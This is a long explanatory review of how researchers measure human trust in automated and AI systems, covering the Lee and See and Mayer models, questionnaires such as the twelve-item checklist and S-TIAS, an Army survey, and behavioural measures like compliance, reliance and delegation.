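# Measuring Human Trust in Human-Machine Teams by Proxy: The Measures, Their Validity and Their Use as Readiness Thresholds

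## What trust is and why it is measured indirectly

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more automated or AI systems working on a shared task, such as a pilot and an autopilot, or an analyst and a program that sorts images. How well the team works depends partly on how much the people trust the machine. They may act on its mistakes if they trust it too much, or discard good output if they trust it too little. Researchers have tried for several decades to measure this trust. Armed forces are interested in it too. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the US military wants intelligent machines to be "trusted partners" of human operators. Trust is an attitude and cannot be observed directly, so researchers record something else, such as questionnaire answers, clicks, eye movements or sweat on the fingers, and infer trust from it.

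*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory task that shows what the inference involves. Twelve people worked with a simulated system that labelled satellite data as showing troop movement or not. Two new labels appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could let a label stand, or open it to see a visual image, a thermal image, a panel of satellite data and the system's stated confidence, and then click to agree or disagree. The system was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others, and the participants did not know these figures. They also had a second task, choosing places on a map for the satellites to photograph next.

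*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who finds a machine trustworthy and someone who does not can make the same decision to go along with it. Suppose two participants both let a "no troops" label stand. If one thinks the system is good at this and the other doubts it but is busy with the map, the computer still logs the same thing for both.

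People already do related work outside the laboratory. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the US Department of Defense's public demonstrations of the system. In them, a user can select a target that the AI has detected, compare the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike.

### What the definition requires

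*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual starting definition of trust, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability.

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, as distinct from their behaviour. Lee and See adopt a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. For the satellite operator, the belief might be that the system has mostly been right so far. The attitude is a favourable view of the system as a help in finding troops, the intention is to accept its next label unless something looks odd, and the behaviour is leaving the label alone. One step does not always lead to the next. An operator may trust an automatic aid and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch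 it on.

The behaviour at the end of the chain is dependence, which means using the machine, including by acting on its output. Many researchers split dependence into compliance (acting on an alert or recommendation) and reliance (leaving the machine alone when it raises no alert). Lee and See call all dependence "reliance".

Trust is also specific to a goal. An operator might trust the system to spot vehicles but not to count them, so Rindfuss and colleagues told their participants to rate their trust in the system for the current task and ignore how it might perform on others.

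Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that without uncertainty and vulnerability, certainty and control replace trust. In the practice trials of the satellite study, the system was always right and the participants knew it, so by this definition they had little occasion to trust it. Vulnerability means having something to lose, which experimenters have to supply in a laboratory. Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, used the same satellite task and based pay on how many labels the participants reclassified and how accurately, so a bad decision cost money. Other experimenters have threatened virtual convoys with explosive attacks. These methods create stakes, but losing part of a bonus is far less serious than striking the wrong target.

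### Trust that fits the machine

Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves trust, and it is a property of the machine. Lee and See draw the two against each other, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the operator's trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust matches what the machine can do, and this is calibrated trust. Above the diagonal lies overtrust, which can lead to misuse: depending on automation where it does not deserve it. Below lies distrust, which can lead to disuse, the rejection of automation that would have helped. (The terms misuse and disuse come from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley.)

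Their examples of misuse are the pilots who did not take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. In the two accidents, overtrust is an explanation for the observed failure to step in.

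Besides calibration, the fit between trust and capability depends on resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. A participant whose ratings hardly differ between the 67% system and the 84% system has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or only to the machine as a whole over the long run.

Using the diagonal requires trust and capability to share a scale, and usually they do not. For example, no point on a slider from "Not at all" to "Completely" corresponds to being right 67% of the time. Researchers can check that trust rises and falls with capability, but they need another standard to say that a given operator trusts the machine too much. One candidate is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but this is a standard for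 behaviour rather than for trust.

Calibrated trust does not guarantee a good result. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) cites studies in which calibration alone was not enough for superior performance. This may be partly because the person and the machine sometimes succeed and fail on much the same cases, so it makes little difference which of them decides.

### Six parts, one of which is trust

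A widely used model of the causes and effects of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wanted to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another, and they separated six things that earlier writers had often treated as the same. Automation researchers have since borrowed the model.

Trust begins with perceived trustworthiness, the trusting person's view of the other party. Its three components are ability (skill in the relevant domain), integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (wishing that person well). A classifier has ability, but it is odd to call it benevolent, so Lee and See translate the three into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

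Propensity to trust is a stable trait of the operator, and it matters most before they have seen the system do anything.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Stites and colleagues note that this makes trust an intention, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude, and that many questionnaires mix the two. Lee and See prefer attitude because defining trust as an intention or behaviour risks confusing it with other influences on what people do, such as workload or the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided.

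Perceived risk is the person's view of what is at stake in the situation, apart from their view of the other party. For the satellite operator, it might include what happens if a troop movement goes unreported. The person takes the risk if their trust is greater than the perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues call this act "risk taking in relationship"; in the satellite task, it would be accepting a label without checking it. The outcome, good or bad, changes the person's view of the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence, which then affects their trust the next time.

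The operator accepts the label when trust exceeds perceived risk, so an observer who sees an acceptance can infer only that trust was higher than perceived risk at that moment, not how much higher. If the stakes rise, the operator may stop accepting labels even though their trust has not changed.

Behaviour that looks like trust can also occur without it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. An operator ordered to accept the classifier's labels could likewise comply without trusting it.

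Kohn and colleagues stress that only one of the six parts is trust itself. The others are its causes, its setting and its products. Mayer and colleagues judged trust to be the hardest part to measure. They thought it would take a survey or something like one, because an observer can see risk-taking but not the willingness behind it.

Trust is what psychologists call a latent construct, which they infer from observations because they cannot observe it directly. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. In the process model, a proxy can come before trust (the operator's opinion of the system's accuracy) or after it (the share of labels she accepts), and in both cases other things affect the measurement. Kohn and colleagues describe inferring trust from behaviour as an inverse problem, in which the researcher sees the effects and has to work back to the cause. For example, an operator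 with a heavy workload may accept every label because she has no time to check, and her acceptance rate will look like high trust. Whether a proxy justifies the inference depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a measure supports conclusions about the construct it is named after.

### The trouble with asking

The most common method is to ask people how much they trust the machine. Even a good questionnaire suits a laboratory better than a mission, because it takes the operator's attention or stops the task. Researchers therefore tend to give longer questionnaires only after a block of work or at the very end. Rindfuss and colleagues gave a standard twelve-item checklist after each six-minute trial. By then the operator may have lost confidence in the machine after an error and regained it, and one score has to cover all of this. Answers given afterwards also depend on memory,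 and Qin and colleagues add that the task's outcome can affect them. Asking also makes people conscious of their own trust, as Stites and colleagues mention.

Shorter questions can be asked more often. In the satellite study, the task paused every 45 seconds while the participant moved a slider to show agreement with the statement "I trust this autonomous system". This gave eight readings per trial and 2,304 in all. In another method, participants report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last report. But a real surveillance post is unlikely to stop every 45 seconds for a rating, and even in the laboratory, frequent questions can add to workload. Kohn and colleagues cite a study in which repeated use of a six-item workload questionnaire raised workload by 18%.

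Clicks, gaze and heartbeats appeal to people who run operations because they could give a continuous reading of trust without any effort from the operator. But to find out which signals go with trust, Rindfuss and colleagues still had to ask people questions, and used the 2,304 slider readings they gave in answer as the values for their model to predict.

### An inventory of about thirty measures

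Kohn and colleagues collected the methods that researchers had used to measure trust in automation. Their searches of three databases, up to June 2020, returned 41,923 results. They discarded most of these as irrelevant and added papers that specialists recommended. They count thirty measures, though their tables list 29, and sort them into three groups: self-report, behavioural and physiological, which includes eye movements. A 2025 review, *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, uses the same groups and reports that researchers often combine them.

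The inventory is useful because Kohn and colleagues also assigned each measure to a part of Mayer's model. They followed the measure's creators if the creators had said which part they meant to capture, and otherwise used their own judgement. The table shows the assignments by family of measures.

| Family | What researchers record | Measures listed | Place on the process model |
|---|---|---|---|
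| Self-report | Answers about the machine, or about oneself | 16 | Perceived trustworthiness, propensity to trust, trust |
| Behavioural | What the person does with the machine, and how the team scores | 9 | Risk-taking for seven; outcomes for team performance; no part given for response time |
| Physiological | Eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity | 4 | Trust, along with perceived risk (heart rate, skin conductance) or perceived trustworthiness (brain activity) |

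The inventory concerns a single operator supervising automation. Kohn and colleagues distinguish this from teams in which people and machines have distinct and interdependent roles, and they cite evidence that the two differ. A measure from the inventory therefore can't be assumed to be valid for a larger team.

Of the 29 measures, only six measure trust alone: five kinds of self-report, and eye tracking. Seven more questionnaires combine trust with perceived trustworthiness, so a high total score may reflect a good opinion of the machine's accuracy as much as a willingness to depend on it.

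The label "trust" is applied most loosely to behavioural measures. Compliance, reliance, delegation and checking all reflect risk-taking, and Kohn and colleagues say that such behaviours are not strictly measures of trust, although researchers commonly call them that. The National Academies committee also observes that many studies concerned with system performance define trust as reliance or compliance.

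Team performance is the only measure in the outcomes category. Kohn and colleagues write that researchers do not generally use outcomes as a proxy for trust, but they include team performance because some researchers have used it under strict controls with a machine that is reliably right. In that setting, an operator who follows the machine scores well, so a rising score suggests rising trust. This inference fails for the 67% satellite system, because an operator who accepts every label will be right about 67% of the time, while one who trusts the system less and checks it skilfully can do better.

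The physiological assignments also call for some caution. If skin conductance reflects both trust and perceived risk, a change in it could come from either. Eye tracking seems less ambiguous because it is assigned to trust alone, but that is hard to reconcile with how Kohn and colleagues describe it. They call looking at the machine the physiological expression of checking up on it, and they class checking as risk-taking behaviour. An operator who opens a label to inspect the image and one who keeps glancing at the system's panel are doing much the same thing, yet the two measures are in different parts of the model.

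## Questionnaires as the reference measure

The slider readings in the satellite study were its reference measure, which is the measure researchers use to check a proxy or train a model. In this field the reference is almost always a questionnaire or a rating. Hartzler, who works with the US Air Force's research laboratory, tested a rating that people can give in real time, so that researchers can compare it with physiological signals from the same moment.

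Questionnaires therefore matter even to people who hope to replace them. If a questionnaire doesn't measure trust, a signal that agrees with it probably doesn't either.

### The twelve-item checklist

According to Kohn and colleagues, the most widely used published questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist from the State University of New York at Buffalo. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force and described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). A journal version followed in 2000. They objected that earlier questionnaires depended on each researcher's theory of trust, and they wanted to start from what people mean by the word.

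Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which words from a list of 138 were related to trust, and described trust and distrust in their own words. This produced a set of 96 words. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words for trust between people, some for trust in automated systems, and some for trust in general. In a third experiment, participants compared the words two at a time and judged how similar they were. The researchers then used a cluster analysis, which groups similar things together, to sort the words into twelve groups, and wrote one statement for each group.

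Five of the statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, that the respondent is wary of it, or that its action will do harm. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is reliable, that it has integrity, or that the respondent is confident in it. The respondent rates each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single score, the researcher reverses the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, so that a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and then either adds up all twelve numbers, for a total between 12 and 84, or averages them.

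Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, found that the work behind the checklist met six of their thirteen guidelines for developing a scale (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). Jian and colleagues did not define trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. They had tested single words, but the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements before publication.

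In the word study, participants rated "familiarity" as unrelated to trust, and an operator can be very familiar with a machine she does not trust. Jian and colleagues kept the word anyway, for continuity with earlier questionnaires. It became the twelfth statement, "I am familiar with the system", and later analyses have repeatedly found that this statement fits badly with the rest.

### Other scales

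The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a nine-item questionnaire from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, present it as a way for the defence community to measure trust in systems such as those that take control of an aircraft to stop it hitting the ground. Some items concern how well the operator understands the system, and the others concern how well it performs. Kohn and colleagues class TOAST as a measure of perceived trustworthiness rather than trust itself, though they note that its developers tested it against existing measures. The items on understanding are harder to interpret as measuring trust, because an operator may trust a system little precisely because they understand when it fails.

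According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), respondents to Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, unresponsive, friendly, part of the team, and so on. The full version has 40 items and the short one 14, although the database's reviewers could find only 11 of those 14 marked in the published list. This format comes closer than most to putting trust and capability on the same scale. If an operator says that a classifier will be reliable 90% of the time and it is right 67% of the time, she has overestimated its reliability. But this comparison works only for items that have a true percentage, which "friendly" does not. It also reveals a mistaken belief about reliability, which is a cause of trust rather than trust itself.

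Many researchers measure trust with a single question. Kohn and colleagues describe a 1996 measure by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray that has one item for trust, rated on a 100-point scale, and another for the respondent's confidence in that rating. Most later users dropped the confidence item, so their results don't show whether a rating was a considered judgement or a guess. In 1994, John Lee and Moray paired a question about trust in the automation with one about confidence in doing the job by hand, on the theory that operators hand over the task when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Asking only whether trust has gone up or down is quicker still, but it doesn't record the starting level, so two operators who give the same answers may trust the machine to very different degrees.

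A single question may detect changes in trust as well as a long questionnaire does. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compares two validated questionnaires with a single item in a COVID-19 triage scenario and reports that all three were equally sensitive to such changes.

### Cutting twelve items to three

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the speed of a single question with the track record of the checklist. They first tested the full checklist in two studies, each with 270 US participants recruited online. Participants read a short story about an AI application and then rated the application. In one story, an assistant on a comparison website helps the reader choose a phone plan. In the low-performance version, the plan it ranked first had poor reception and too little data. In a low-integrity version,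 it had put paying companies at the top of the list without saying so. Average trust in the assistant was 3.38 out of 7 after poor performance and 5.03 after good performance. It was 2.83 when integrity was low and 5.09 when integrity was high.

The Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) reduces the checklist to three items: being confident in the AI assistant, finding it reliable, and being able to trust it. The score is their average. These items were chosen because they did best when each item was assessed on how strongly it correlated with the rest of the scale, how removing it changed the scale's internal consistency, and how strongly it correlated with participants' stated intention to follow the system.

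Two further studies, with 362 participants in all, gave some people the full checklist and others the short version. The short version separated the good assistant from the bad one slightly better. Average scores differed by 2.1 standard deviations for performance and 1.9 for integrity, against 1.6 and 1.8 for the full checklist. The short version's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. For three items, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.92, so participants were treating the three statements as almost the same question. This consistency makes the score dependable but is little evidence of what the statements measure.

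These results come from participants who read about an AI system but never used one. The S-TIAS predicted their intentions well, but McGrath and colleagues had chosen its items partly because they correlated with intentions in the earlier studies, so a good result was likely. They recommend further studies of actual behaviour. They kept no items about integrity, so a researcher cannot tell from a low score whether the operator thinks the system is incompetent or thinks it is serving someone else.

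The same system also scored differently on the two versions. After reading about the poorly performing assistant, people who filled in the full checklist gave it an average of 3.45, and people who filled in the short version gave it 2.66. This may be partly because bad advice about phone plans does not make an assistant seem deceptive or harmful, so the reverse-scored distrust items keep the full checklist's average higher. If an organisation set 3 as the lowest acceptable trust score, this assistant would pass on the full checklist and fail on the short version.

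### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Reversing the distrust items makes sense only if distrust is simply the absence of trust. Jian and colleagues believed it was, because the ratings for trust and distrust in their word study correlated at about -0.95. But each data point in that correlation was a word. The correlation shows that people rate words like "betray" as close to distrust and far from trust. It does not show that an operator who trusts a particular machine more must distrust it less.

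Later researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, to study how people answer the checklist after working with a machine. In 2008, Randall Spain and colleagues had 60 students do a monitoring task with an automated aid, and found that two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, repeated the analysis with data from six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets. They also found two factors in 503 usable checklists from 91 people.

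The correlations show why. Leaving out familiarity, the trust items correlated with each other at 0.77 to 0.90, and the distrust items at 0.54 to 0.76. Trust items correlated with reversed distrust items at only 0.25 to 0.54. This correlation was higher, at 0.43 to 0.69, on each person's first checklist alone, so trust and distrust ratings may become less closely related as people gain experience of a system or fill in the form repeatedly. Wright and colleagues had also discarded checklists in which someone gave much the same rating to most of the trust items and most of the distrust items. This should have made trust and distrust look more like opposites, but there were still two factors.

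A single score can therefore hide a real difference. An operator who gives every trust item a 5 and every distrust item a 2 scores 65 in total, while one who gives every trust item a 7 and every distrust item a 5 scores 64. Their totals are almost the same, but the second operator is both more impressed by the machine and much more suspicious of it, so he might well rely on it and check it constantly.

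The two factors may still result only from how the items are worded. All five distrust items are negative statements and all seven trust items are positive ones, and people tend to answer negative statements differently whatever the topic. McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors, say they could not rule out this explanation. Because the checklist has no negatively worded trust items, more data from the same twelve statements will not show whether wording is the cause.

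The distrust items seem to measure something different from what other trust questionnaires measure. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the checklist with a 2017 questionnaire by Eric Chancey and colleagues, which covers Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. In data from 129 students in four flight-simulation experiments, the two questionnaires were only weakly related. The distrust score predicted none of the three parts of Chancey's scale.

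The choice of questionnaire also changed what the experiments seemed to find. In one, participants with three tasks reported more trust on the checklist than participants with two, while Chancey's scale showed no difference. In another, a heavier workload affected trust on Chancey's scale but not on the checklist. Whether a researcher finds a physiological sign of trust could therefore depend on which questionnaire is the reference.

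### Bias and altered questions

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the checklist skews towards positive ratings. At least 100 research reports had used it unaltered by then. The skew matters a good deal to anyone who treats 4, the middle of the scale, as the point where distrust turns into trust, but little to someone comparing two machines on the same checklist, since it should affect both.

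But most researchers do not use the checklist or any other published questionnaire. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common method was a home-made scale, often a single item like "To what degree do you trust this system?" Such a question may measure trust well, but nobody has checked whether it does, and a 5 on one laboratory's question has no known relation to a 5 on another's.

Others edit a published questionnaire. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) examines this practice for the checklist and warns that altering the components of a validated measure can easily undermine its validity. Even replacing "the system" with "the robot" may make respondents imagine a body and a personality. Dropping the items about deception, which can seem absurd for factory equipment, removes most of the checklist's coverage of distrust. The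 S-TIAS also drops nine items and replaces "the system" with "the AI assistant", but its developers tested it again after making these changes.

Questionnaires designed to measure trust between people, or trust in automation, may also miss what is specific to teams that mix people and machines. In a team of three soldiers and two drones, for instance, "I can trust the system" might refer to one drone, to both, or to the whole team, including the colleague at the controls. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from this concern and examines how well existing surveys pick up trust in such teams. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which also carry a corrigendum to it.

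### A survey for soldiers

The US Army has tried to write a questionnaire for its own circumstances. In 2023 the Department of Defense set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory took on measuring trust in AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* and considered the existing questionnaires too general. Researchers had validated them mostly on civilians or on young personnel with little operational experience, and few of those people had ever had to decide whether to trust a lethal machine.

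They collected data from 114 soldiers, mainly infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What the soldiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two missions without robots, then with the armed robots and drones projected for 2030 and for 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated lethal drone and a simulated armed four-legged robot |
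| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks; 11 were in a platoon that used the lethal drone |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from a drone; six trained with an armed four-legged robot |

At several events the soldiers answered questionnaires more than once, for example before training, after it, and again after using the machine. The drone part of the live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken, and the armed robot malfunctioned, so only four of its six operators finished a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues regard the broken drones as important evidence about trust in their own right. The soldiers had seen more of their machines' weaknesses than people who only read a paragraph about a phone-plan assistant.

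The researchers consulted a major and a sergeant first class at West Point when writing the survey. They asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier is paired with, in actions where a mistake could be fatal. These included staying concealed, avoiding fire on one's own side, providing covering fire, guarding a flank, and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Some questions used a 1-to-5 scale, some were true or false, and some took a short written answer.

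The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event. If the survey measured trust, the questions about trust should have grouped together, but the analysis found four factors. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another how negligent or dangerous it was, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth, which the researchers call an odd outcome, consisted of positive questions about trust that loaded negatively. The researchers concluded that this version of the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suggested that the cause might be some questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

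The negative sign may be a minor concern, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary and an analyst can often reverse it. The bigger problem is that the positive questions about trust formed a separate factor from the questions about whether the device worked and whether it was dangerous. The other three factors fit Mayer's model. Whether the device works is a matter of perceived ability, how dangerous it is is closely related to perceived risk, and comparing it with a soldier brings in the alternative to using it. An army should want to know all of this, but adding the factors up would not give a measure of trust.

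The analysis also used a small sample of 67 soldiers across three events. One of the HRI Scale Database's guidelines is to have at least ten people for each question in the initial list. That would allow for six questions here, and a survey with four factors almost certainly had more. The soldiers also answered questions about different systems, including a flying drone, a walking robot and planning software, so some of the factors may reflect differences between the systems. Mezzacappa and colleagues plan to use the results to improve the next version.

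### How the errors reach the proxy

Questionnaire results are easiest to defend when the same people answer the same questions several times, or when similar groups answer them about different machines. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control used it on ten drives over two months. Their scores on the checklist rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Even if every score was somewhat too high, the pattern is still informative about how trust changed.

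Questionnaires are a weaker guide to how much trust a person has in absolute terms, and they do not measure skill. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, stresses that the checklist and the S-TIAS record beliefs, which do not show that someone can do a task correctly. Verí also pooled three studies in which people rated their knowledge of AI and then took a test on it, and found a correlation of only about 0.06 between the ratings and the test scores. Evidence from real operations is even scarcer. Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in automation measures for aeromedical settings*, found several good questionnaires that look suitable for military and medical aviation, but say that researchers still need to test how well they work there.

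When researchers fit a proxy to a questionnaire, the questionnaire's errors affect it in different ways. One can think of a rating as a sum:

rating = trust + bias + noise

Random variation in the ratings, such as a slip of the finger on a slider, makes every proxy look worse than it is. If this noise accounts for 30% of the variation in the ratings, even a proxy that measures the other 70% perfectly can have a correlation with them of at most about 0.84, the square root of 0.7. Collecting more ratings helps because random errors tend to cancel out.

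A constant bias, such as everyone answering half a point too high, leaves the correlation unchanged. A model trained on these ratings will still rank moments or people correctly. But its estimates will also be half a point too high, so anyone who sets a pass mark on them will pass some people who should have failed.

The most troublesome kind of bias changes with the situation. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists social desirability among the limits of self-report. People give the answer they think will look good, and they may do so more when a commander or the machine's developer is in the room. Workload may also bias ratings. In one of the experiments that Yamani and colleagues reanalysed, an alarm was right 70% of the time throughout, but ratings of trust in it fell when a separate tracking task became harder. The participants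 may really have trusted it less, or they may just have been more irritable.

Suppose it was the second, and that workload correlates with the ratings at -0.5. Suppose also that heart rate is unrelated to trust but correlates with workload at 0.6. Heart rate will then correlate with the ratings at 0.6 × -0.5, or -0.3, and a researcher could report it as a modest physiological sign of trust. Collecting more data would make this result look more certain. Adding sensors that detect workload better would improve the model's predictions of the ratings but not its detection of trust.

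## How reliance, compliance and other behaviour are scored

In most tasks with automation, the computer already logs every click, so researchers can score behaviour simply by counting. They can choose from many different counts, which can lead to conflicting conclusions.

The simplest case is a machine that either raises an alert or stays silent. Compliance is the share of alerts that the operator acts on, and reliance is the share of non-alerts that she leaves alone. The agreement rate is the share of all her decisions that match the machine's. Suppose that the satellite system labels 100 scenes and raises 30 alerts for troop movement. The operator follows 24 of the alerts and leaves alone 63 of the 70 non-alerts:

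compliance = 24 / 30 = 0.80

reliance = 63 / 70 = 0.90

agreement = (24 + 63) / 100 = 0.87

Agreement is an average of compliance and reliance, weighted by how often alerts and non-alerts occur, so it can change even if the operator's behaviour doesn't. If there had been 70 alerts and 30 non-alerts, the same compliance and reliance rates would have given an agreement rate of 0.83.

There is also a psychological reason to separate compliance and reliance. Joachim Meyer drew the distinction in 2001, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the two as somewhat independent responses, affected by different factors. An operator who has had many false alarms has good reason to ignore the next alarm, but not to doubt the machine when it is silent.

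Kohn and colleagues warn that turning counts into rates can introduce errors. Following 4 of 5 alerts and following 24 of 30 both give a compliance rate of 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.96 with 5 alerts and from about 0.63 to 0.90 with 30.

Signal detection theory offers a standard for how much weight the operator ought to give the machine, which none of these rates provides. It assumes that a person reports a target when the evidence for it passes some cutoff. An alert should lower the operator's cutoff and a non-alert should raise it, so the distance between her two cutoffs measures how much the machine influences her. If a machine raises an alert for 80% of real troop movements and for 20% of scenes without any, an alert multiplies the odds of a troop movement by four and a non-alert divides them by four. An ideal operator whose own errors were unrelated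 to the machine's would then require evidence sixteen times as strong after a non-alert as after an alert. If a real operator's cutoffs are closer together than that, she is giving the machine too little weight. Estimating the cutoffs requires enough trials of each kind and a record of which scenes really contained troop movements.

### The formulas, and what else could explain the scores

The table lists the usual behavioural measures. Most of the definitions follow Kohn and colleagues, and the formula for switching is from He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

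| Measure | Formula | Value read as more trust | Another cause of the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Alerts followed / alerts | Higher | The operator has no time to check |
| Reliance | Non-alerts left alone / non-alerts | Higher | She is busy with another task |
| Agreement rate | Decisions matching the machine's / all decisions | Higher | She would have given the same answer unaided |
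| Switch fraction | Switches to the machine's answer / initial disagreements | Higher | She was unsure of her own answer |
| Delegation | Tasks handed over / tasks she could have handed over | Higher | She doubts her own ability |
| Intervention | Takeovers / opportunities to take over | Lower | She is too busy to take over |
| Verification | Outputs checked / outputs received | Lower | Checking is slow or costly |
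| Decision time | Time from recommendation to decision | Shorter | The case is easy |
| Response time | Time from event to response | Longer | She is tired or occupied elsewhere |
| Stakes in a trust game | Money sent to the machine / money available | Higher | She enjoys a gamble |

The trust game comes from economics. The participant receives some money and can send part of it to a partner, knowing that the amount sent may triple. Experimenters studying automation usually run the game after the participant has worked with the machine for a while, so it reflects the trust built up by then.

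Some researchers use these terms differently, reserving "compliance" for cases in which the operator first disagreed with the machine, which makes it much the same as switching. Others measure reliance by how many of the automation's failures the operator detects, and take fewer detections to mean more reliance. Research on AI advice often uses "reliance" for following any advice, whether or not there was an alert. Terms like "over-reliance" and "relative AI reliance" below use this broader sense.

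People may also agree out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and that 1,053 paid testers in a separate experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Comparing scores across different kinds of machine is also risky. With a decision aid, the operator only has to accept or reject a recommendation. If she distrusts an autonomous system, she may have to decide whether to take full control of it, which is a bigger step. Kohn and colleagues suggest that the two decisions may involve different mental processes, in which case compliance and takeovers might not be comparable.

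### Handing over, taking back and checking

Delegation looks like one of the better signs of trust because the operator has to act to give up control. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built a system that uses delegation to detect overtrust. In their online experiment, 116 participants flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to let the drone look for potholes or to inspect the image themselves. The drone's inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. Okamura and Yamada designed the images so that people would be right more than 75% of the time.

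The detection rule compares two pairs of probabilities. A participant who chooses the automatic inspection presumably expects the drone to do better than she would. If she would in fact do better than the drone, the rule counts the choice as overtrust:

overtrust = (trust > self-confidence) and (own ability > drone's reliability)

Trust here means the participant's estimate of the drone's success rate, and self-confidence means her estimate of her own. The system observed only her choice, and the experimenters supplied the second inequality. When the system detected overtrust in the current choice and in at least one of the previous two, it showed or played a warning. These simple warnings significantly changed what people chose. Participants who received no warnings kept choosing the automatic inspection in bad weather, even though the screen always displayed the drone's reliability.

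The warnings may well be useful, but the rule can misdiagnose the problem. Suppose a participant correctly believes that the drone is right 50% of the time in fog, but wrongly believes that she would be right only 40% of the time. She delegates, which counts as overtrust under the rule. But her trust in the drone is well calibrated, and her mistake is about her own ability. She might also delegate because it is less work.

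An intervention rate is hard to interpret without knowing what other means of control the operator had. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Intervention is often described as the opposite of reliance, and on that reading the rise in interruptions would indicate less trust, even though the same users delegate more. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

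How often operators take over from automation may understate their distrust. Kohn and colleagues cite a proposal by John Lee and Neville Moray that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic. If so, an operator takes over only when her distrust is strong enough to overcome this reluctance, and operators who rarely take over could still have a fair amount of mild distrust.

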